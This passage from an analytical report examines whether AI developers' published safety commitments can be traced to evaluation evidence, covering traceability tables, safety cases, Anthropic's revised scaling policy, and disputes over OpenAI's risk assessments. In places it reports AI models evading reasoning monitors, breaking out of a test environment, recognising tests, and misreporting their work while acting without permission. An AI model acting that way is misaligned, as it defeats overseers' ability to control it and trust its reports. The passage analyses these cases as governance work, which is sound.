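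Developers could avoid some of this work with a standard sheet for each evaluation. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, could provide one. A card could supply the evaluation's version, settings and results, and several commitments could link to the same card. The developer would still have to add the commitment, pass criterion, decision and owner, because whoever documents a benchmark can't know what a particular company has promised to do about the score.

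### Whether the table would reward paperwork

The obvious objection is that companies would learn to fill in the traceability table without becoming any safer. A developer could link every commitment to some test and report 100% coverage. It could also raise its coverage by deleting commitments that are hard to test, or by raising a threshold so high that its models would not reach it.

The last worry is plausible. In 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reports that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more accurately, which may be right. Mowshowitz generally expects AI companies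 to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Changing a threshold in this way would not affect a coverage percentage.

That is a good argument against publishing the percentage alone or rewarding anyone for it, but a weaker one against the links. If each record includes the version of the commitment, a reader can take a result from before the change and ask whether the model would have met the old threshold. Without the version, the rewritten threshold replaces the old one and the question may never come up.

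Explicit links also make weak evidence easier to criticise. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the autonomy evaluations were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further gains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the conclusion therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. In a traceability table, the evidence cell would have been filled, but the entry "survey of 16 staff" would have let readers see that the evidence might be weak. METR could see what the conclusion was based on, and it found that the February report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

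The paperwork would also be modest. The steer-by-wire system that NHTSA studied had 81 functional safety requirements, whereas Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. If each threshold needed ten records for each of three models, a risk report would come with 120 records, which is little compared with the 186 pages of the August report. Most of the effort would go into deciding what score counts as crossing a threshold, which a developer has to do anyway if its evaluations are to affect what it does.

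## The cases for structured safety arguments and for flexible reporting

A traceability table can show that a developer ran a test, compared the score with its criterion and recorded a decision. Somebody still has to judge whether the test was good enough to justify the decision. Advocates of safety cases want developers to write out that judgement as an argument that others can challenge. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead promised less about what it will do and reported regularly on the risks it sees and its reasons for going ahead.

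### Arguing for an outcome

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It spread to other industries partly because accidents had raised doubts about the older approach, in which companies followed fixed design rules without having to think through the safety of the whole system.

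In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want AI developers to write a safety case before a major decision such as a release. The developer has to argue that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. It isn't enough to show that the design follows a standard or that the developer used state-of-the-art tests. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

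This requires more than a complete set of trace links. Even if a developer ran all ten evaluations it had promised and took every step its framework requires, Buhl and colleagues would still ask why a model that passes those evaluations is safe enough. The developer would have to defend the thresholds in its framework as well as its compliance with them.

It would also have to define "safe enough". In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Operating experience alone could not practically show that a system meets this standard, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event (3 ÷ 0.0000001).

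In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a qualitative objective, "no unacceptable risk", because they think connecting test results to a numerical risk limit would suggest a rigour nobody can yet achieve. That seems right, but a qualitative objective gives reviewers no figure to hold the developer to.

### An inability argument, step by step

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. They work down from the objective to a test result, much as the steering engineers worked down from a safety goal to a limit in milliseconds.

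They first separate conventional attacks from novel ones. For conventional attacks, they choose risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, an AI model helps a technical non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

Nobody can safely test that on a real power grid, so testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Suppose a developer uses 50 of them (the numbers here are invented). Non-experts with only an internet search engine solve 12, and non-experts who also have the AI model solve 21. Apprentices with only the search engine solve 30. The AI model helps the non-experts but doesn't raise them to the apprentices' level, so the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern.

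A trace record like the one sketched earlier for automated research would hold only some of this argument:

| Part | In the example | In the trace record? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Yes |
| Evidence | Non-experts with the model solve 21 of 50 exercises | Yes |
| Criterion | Below the apprentices' 30 | Yes |
| Assumptions | The exercises resemble real systems, the 12 and the 30 are accurate, and the testers brought out the model's full abilities | No |
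| Reasoning | Someone who fails at the exercises would also fail at the real attack | No |
| Defeaters | The testers may have picked exercises that the model does badly on | No |

Goemans and colleagues want developers to openly list defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument could fail. One defeater they include is the commercial pressure to choose tests that a model will do badly on.

The developer reasons by substitution, replacing a claim about real attacks with a claim about exercises, and by decomposition, splitting a broad claim into narrower ones. Decomposition is valid only if the narrower claims cover everything in the broad one. Nobody can list every risk model, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" ones, where the attacker needs the least sophisticated help. They think an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to be very dangerous under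 other risk models.

That last inference can be challenged. A model might be nearly useless to a novice who can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, and still save an expert weeks of searching through code. A reader who sees the reasoning can raise this objection and ask for a test with experts, but would probably miss it if the report gave only "21, below 30, pass".

### Adding the argument to the links

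The missing parts can also make a correct record misleading. Suppose another team gives the non-experts an agent built on the same model, with a web browser and tools for running code, and they solve 34 exercises. The old record is still accurate, because the developer did run the evaluation and the score of 21 did meet the criterion. But the testers had not brought out the model's full abilities, so the conclusion no longer follows.

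A safety case also makes it easier to see how doubts add up. The conclusion in this example depends on at least five things: the choice of risk model, the exercises, the baselines, the effort to bring out the model's abilities, and the correctness of the result. If each is 95% likely to be sound and they are independent, the chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as true or false, but suggest that future work could assign them probabilities.

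Supporters of traceability can reply that car makers already combine it with safety arguments, since ISO 26262 requires both trace links and a safety case. In the steering example, the links lead from the 100 ms limit to a passing test, and the safety case has to explain why a car whose unintended torque ends within 100 ms stays in its lane. Without the links, the safety case may cite a test of an older version. The safety case is still needed because the links may lead to a test that proves little.

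AI developers could combine them in the same way. They would give each claim and assumption an identifier, and the trace record would link to the ones the result supports. After receiving the second team's score of 34, the developer would mark the assumption about the model's full abilities as suspect, and then every claim that depends on it.

An obstacle to this, according to Feakins and colleagues, is that frontier AI lacks the kind of regulations and standards from which companies in established industries can derive detailed safety requirements. They suggest that an equivalent of ASILs could help. Until such standards exist, each developer has to argue for its own criteria, and two developers could reach different conclusions from the same score.

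### Whether developers can write safety cases yet

Experts disagree about how much is feasible. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already write basic safety cases and should start, because people would learn the method by using it, but they warned decision-makers not to rely on the early attempts. Goemans and colleagues did not think a comprehensive case, covering all risks over a system's whole life, was feasible at the time. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute accept in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case, but they are optimistic that sketches and templates will solve many of the open problems.

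The cyber template quickly became outdated. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as able to identify severe software vulnerabilities automatically, and mentions three Anthropic models that carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. A developer could hardly argue that models like these are incapable of helping an attacker.

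Buhl and colleagues expected this to happen as models improved. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm (control), that the model reliably chooses not to cause it (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments, so safety cases may be easiest to write for less capable models, where they are least needed.

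Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, support safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have adapted them. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and the tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety. For AI, the equivalent decisions would include choices about training, such as whether to limit what a model learns about weapons.

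Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues gives no argument linking its claim about novel attacks to the supporting evidence. That evidence is that the developer watches for such attacks, will revise the safety case and can take the model offline. The gap matters because a developer that notices a new attack may still be too late to prevent the damage, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge.

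A safety case written at the last moment can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, worries that writing safety cases harms the writers' thinking, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answer is good for a company that starts early and is willing to change its plans, but less convincing for one that starts a month before a launch.

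Safety cases see limited use in practice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier developers do not give their customers safety cases for their models. A company that builds a product on one of these models therefore can't use the developer's argument in its own safety case.

Some published reports come close, though. Anthropic builds the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report around eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability argument. Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, which is a control argument. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The section also lists limitations that work like defeaters, such as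 the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Unlike the author of a safety case, Anthropic doesn't have to conclude that its models are safe enough, since the report's purpose is to state whatever level of risk Anthropic finds.

### Why Anthropic gave up its if-then commitments

Anthropic's early policies had an if-then structure. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get them ready in time. A reader could in principle trace such a commitment from the capability test to the safeguards or the pause.

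In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the new approach to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

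Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. When the evidence about a model is evenly balanced, everyone involved has a reason to prefer finding that it hasn't crossed a threshold, because the company may otherwise have to pause for years. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt this pressure.

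The pressure would have grown because some of the safeguards for higher levels looked out of reach, including protecting a model's weights from theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky considers the highest security level on a scale by the research organisation RAND impossible to achieve at present. He argues that a company works harder towards a goal that is ambitious but achievable.

Anthropic had also found that rules fixed in advance could be hard to apply. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra time had improved them. It had replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The policy also called for a safety margin that Anthropic's methods couldn't measure with confidence.

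The problem worsened as models improved. When Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, it called the assessments behind that decision "more subjective than we would like". It published version 3.0 two weeks later.

These difficulties are at least as good a reason to clarify the thresholds as to weaken the consequences. The new policy was still ambiguous, and Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for automated research within six weeks. After reviewing the first year, the company had already concluded that the policy should be more flexible and that it should track its own compliance better. Trace links would help with that tracking. The arguments from competition and distorted incentives are better reasons for removing the pause.

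### What Anthropic promises instead

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, which it considers too rigid for future models. Supporters of safety cases take the same view.

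The policy adds two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade itself on. Anthropic may revise these goals, but it promises to try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it.

Anthropic justifies its decisions in recurring risk reports and must also record any important departure from the safeguards it described before. If it considers a model dangerous, it must say so even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. When a comparison with competitors' models is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer is required only under certain conditions.

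Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet. These promises address the competition problem directly, but they are hard to trace because, as Anthropic admits, it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

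### The people who relied on the old promise

The obvious objection is that people had believed Anthropic, which had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some critics say people made career decisions because of it. For them, the promise was valuable because it would hold when it became hard to keep.

Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.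 The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund find that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. A careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional, but it is hard to blame readers who missed this.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add new forms of reporting. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

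Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and other companies may weaken their own policies without adding any reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest some low-cost commitments Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals. They think the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

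Events since then give some support to both sides. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of candour, and Anthropic might have found it harder to say so if that had triggered a pause. But the declaration was in a prospectus, where a misleading statement can have legal consequences, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the candour.

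Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, so this shows that a developer can hold models back without such a commitment. The pause is also narrower than the one Anthropic had promised, which covered development as well as deployment.

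In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes laws to control the pace. Such laws would address the competition problem better than any company's policy could. Williams and Freund had already argued that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

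### What would count as a satisfactory link

The three views set different standards for connecting a promise with evidence:

| View | A satisfactory link | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A specific promise, a criterion set before the test, the result and the decision | A candid report with no criterion to compare the result with |
| Safety case | An argument from the result to "safe enough", with its assumptions and defeaters | A complete record of every promised test |
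| Flexible reporting | A regular, candid account of the risk, the weaknesses of the evidence and the reasons for the decision | A firm promise that the developer would abandon under pressure |

One document could satisfy all three when the results are favorable. In the cyber example, a developer could record the score of 21 against its criterion of 30, argue that the exercises are realistic, and admit that it hadn't tested experts.

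Given the score of 34, someone who treats commitments as requirements would look up the response the developer had promised for a score above 30 and count anything less as a breach. A supporter of safety cases would withhold approval until the developer had a new argument, perhaps that its safeguards stop attackers from using the ability. Under flexible reporting, the developer would have to publish the result and say how dangerous it thought the model was, but could still release the model if it explained why the benefits justified the risk.

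## Whether published commitments are precise enough to check

A trace link between a sentence in a safety framework and a test result is useful only if the result can show whether the developer kept the promise in that sentence. ISO 26262 addresses this by requiring every safety requirement to be written so that it is unambiguous and verifiable. AI developers follow no such rule, and it is often hard to say what would count as breaking one of their commitments.

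### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on SaferAI's proposal for risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December, gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 grades.

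Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that adopts the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20% and 70%, their totals would be 35% and 45%, but the peer ceiling would be 65%. The actual peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

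| Dimension | What it covers | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks and how harm could come about | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and the measurable limits that follow | 39% | 17% |

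The four ceilings average 54%, so the dimensions probably count equally.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, which is one of the lowest-scoring criteria and a very important one for tracing. Scores were often low because companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to helping outsiders hold it to account.

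Many of the criteria are about whether a practice appears in the framework at all, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that a reader can check 34% of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues list three limitations: a company's practice may differ from its documents, they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and scoring involves subjective judgement. Because the criteria follow SaferAI's own proposal, a company with a sound but different approach could also lose marks.

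Some of the graded documents are out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. OpenAI added a second framework in May and was rewriting the first by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The newer documents haven't removed the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but still recommends replacing its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

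### Three commitments compared

Commitments from three leading developers show how much the wording matters:

| Developer | Commitment | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a risk report every three to six months | The publication dates |
| OpenAI | Document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable | Access to OpenAI's files |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluate an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | A definition of "meaningful" and "material" |

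Anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps its commitment to publish risk reports on schedule, because the commitment concerns publication rather than the level of danger. The company published a report in August 2026, so the next is due by the end of February 2027. However, Anthropic could meet the commitment by publishing a poor report.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May, OpenAI promises to document "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. An auditor inside the company could ask for the file and check whether it covers both points, but an outsider can't unless OpenAI publishes it. The same is true of the test scores that OpenAI says it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. The framework doesn't include these scores,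 which a car engineer would call pass criteria.

Gallagher, a critic who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, quotes the Google DeepMind wording in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

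The quoted wording doesn't settle whether that jump in score is material. Most people would say it is, but Google could answer that solving more puzzles doesn't make a model more dangerous.

### Rewriting the vague commitment

A verifiable version needs a trigger that two people would apply in the same way. A rise of ten percentage points on a benchmark would be simple, but it could never happen once a model had scored above 90%. The share of wrong answers works better at the top of the scale. The commitment could become two requirements, so that each has its own evidence:

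- R-1: When a new version makes at most half as many errors as the last fully evaluated version on any benchmark in list B, Google DeepMind shall run all its dangerous-capability evaluations on the new version before release.
- R-2: When Google DeepMind releases a version to which R-1 applies, it shall publish the evaluation results and the version's identifier on the same day.

Deep Think would have easily triggered R-1 if ARC-AGI-2 were in list B, because its error rate on that benchmark fell from 68.9% to 15.4%, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. R-2 goes further than the wording Gallagher quotes, but without R-2 only Google could check R-1.

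Google could no longer decide after seeing the scores whether an improvement was big enough to matter. It also couldn't rely on tests of an earlier version or release the model before publishing the results.

These losses matter. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a model that improves from 98 to 99 correct answers has halved its errors, so one lucky answer could trigger weeks of testing. List B would therefore need long benchmarks, preferably on subjects related to the risks. A version could also become more dangerous in a way that no benchmark on the list measures. Google could address that by keeping its original wording as a second trigger, which would let it use its judgement to add evaluations but not to skip them. Google says it did run further evaluations for Deep Think, so the main extra work would have been publishing them.

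A number in a commitment isn't enough if the scope is unclear. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a model may lie on the MASK benchmark. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could still see the conflict within days, and xAI had to give a reason. xAI would have had much less room to argue for an exemption if the commitment had specified "every model that xAI releases".

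### The dispute over OpenAI's risk assessments

A September 2026 complaint tested OpenAI's wording in a similar way. OpenAI had written its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with California's SB 53. The framework covers four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

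Four passages of the framework matter for the complaint:

- OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers".
- When it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
- Apart from those on AI self-improvement, the tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".
- When a model launches, OpenAI will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting".

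There are three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint on 14 September. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in preview in June and in full in July, then GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any category. The Midas Project said the loss-of-control assessment was among those missing, although OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

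OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework. It said that this framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer one explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's newer framework never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model, and it doesn't attach particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI could also argue that using the exploratory tiers wasn't yet "practicable". Forlini describes a stronger commitment, in which OpenAI assigns each model a tier in every category and takes set measures for each tier.

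But OpenAI does promise to publish details of its assessments and describes loss of control as one of the risks it assesses. So the Midas Project has a stronger case about the missing assessment than about the missing tier labels.

The gap is also much smaller for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. It explains that the model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is nearly the definition of Tier 3 in the newer framework, so a reader can infer the tier even though it isn't stated.

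The Astra system card gives evidence about loss of control but doesn't say whether the model reaches Tier 2, though OpenAI had the information to make that judgement. The card reports that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told them to. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions. Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including this kind of monitoring. The finding might put Astra in Tier 2, or the evasion might be too limited to count as reliable.

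A court or regulator would have to decide whether the system card contains enough "details" to keep the promise. The Midas Project's reading seems closer to what an ordinary reader would expect, but OpenAI's wording gives the company a plausible defence.

### What happened after the complaint

Two weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

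The decision is evidence that OpenAI takes such results seriously, and it shows that the company has some standard for this behaviour. The loss-of-control tiers don't contain such a standard, because they describe what a model can do, not how often it may act without permission. An outsider can't trace the cancellation to a published criterion or tell whether Astra met the same standard by a wide margin.

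On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

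The suit may establish whether OpenAI's broader safety statements were misleading, but that wouldn't necessarily decide what "details of these assessments" means.

### When nobody can measure the risk well

Developers can reasonably reply that they can't write precise limits for things nobody knows how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an OpenAI policy proposal, says that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, and it treats the right level of detail in a framework as an open choice. xAI's limit illustrates the risk, because a developer could train a model to do better on MASK without making it more honest elsewhere.

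This reply is convincing for capability thresholds but much less so for commitments about who decides, what the company publishes and when. SaferAI's figures support this distinction. In risk analysis, where the science is least mature, the peer ceiling is only 39%. In governance it is 75%, yet the median company scores 20%. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero, although doing so requires no new scientific method.

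A developer can also commit precisely to reporting a judgement that is itself imprecise. OpenAI could commit to publishing a loss-of-control tier or the words "not determined" on the day of each release, with its reasons and the evaluations it considered. This would require no new metric, and readers could easily check whether OpenAI had kept the commitment. For Astra, OpenAI could have written "not determined, because evasion occurred mainly under instruction", and critics could then have challenged the reasoning.

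A commitment should also specify what happens when a measurement isn't available. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were required only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked (Fortune, 2026). But according to Gallagher, OpenAI has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If a safeguard depends on a condition that the developer can't measure, the developer benefits from the lack of good evidence.

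In its newer framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If this were a firm rule, it would be checkable even with poor measurements, because the developer would have to apply the safeguards unless it published evidence that the model was below the threshold. However, weak tests would lead to restrictions on some harmless models, which would give the developer a commercial reason to improve its tests.

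Legal enforcement may discourage precise wording, because under SB 53 each precise sentence in a framework creates another way to break the law. Gallagher points out that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework for legal compliance just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. OpenAI also has two frameworks, and in the legally binding one it qualifies its commitments with "where appropriate", "as appropriate" or a close variant at least seven times. Companies may have good reasons for separating the two documents, but a reader who traces only the legally binding one will find fewer commitments that can be checked against test results.

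## Whether changes to commitments and models can be followed

Readers can use a precise commitment only if they know which version is in force, and they can use an evaluation result only if it describes the model people are using. Commitments and models can both change within weeks. Engineers on a car project track such changes through baselines and trace links, but outsiders have to compare an AI developer's old and new documents themselves and rely on the developer to explain what it changed in the model.

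### Changes that developers don't announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers can learn about a revised safety framework from the developer's account of it, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers.

Zhu counts a change as material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asks whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three weakened commitments show the possible answers:

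| Developer | Old commitment | New commitment | Developer's account | Zhu's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if mitigations reduce the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improving the framework every six months | Do so at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable external research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Doesn't mention it | Silent |

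Microsoft's readers learn that the schedule changed, but not that the interval doubled. Zhu handles such cases by calculating two rates. If A is the number of announced changes, P the number of partially announced ones and S the number of silent ones, then:

- Strict rate = (P + S) ÷ (A + P + S)
- Lenient rate = S ÷ (A + P + S)

Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 2.2 to 3.0 made 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 unannounced. The strict rate counts both the partially announced and the unannounced changes (58 of 86, or 67%), while the lenient rate counts only the unannounced ones (27 of 86, or 31%).

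In an account of about 14,000 words, Anthropic explained why it was loosening the central promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

For eight of the 12 pairs, the developer published some account of its revisions. Those eight pairs contain 392 material changes. The developers did not fully identify 252 of them (64%), including 118 (30% of all the changes) that they did not identify at all. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

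The rates depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu groups the changes by section of the framework and counts a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher rates, which count each change separately, matter more for tracing because a trace link goes to a particular commitment, not a section.

### Most changes weaken a commitment

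Across all 12 pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening. Without those cases, the share is 70%.

A company can weaken a commitment without making its policy worse. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritise frequent testing over better methods. Readers still need to know about such a change to judge the reason for it.

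Developers were also less clear about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely.

Google DeepMind, for example, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" in version 2.0 of its framework to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" in version 3.0. Google's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened", which Zhu counts as a partial announcement of the change.

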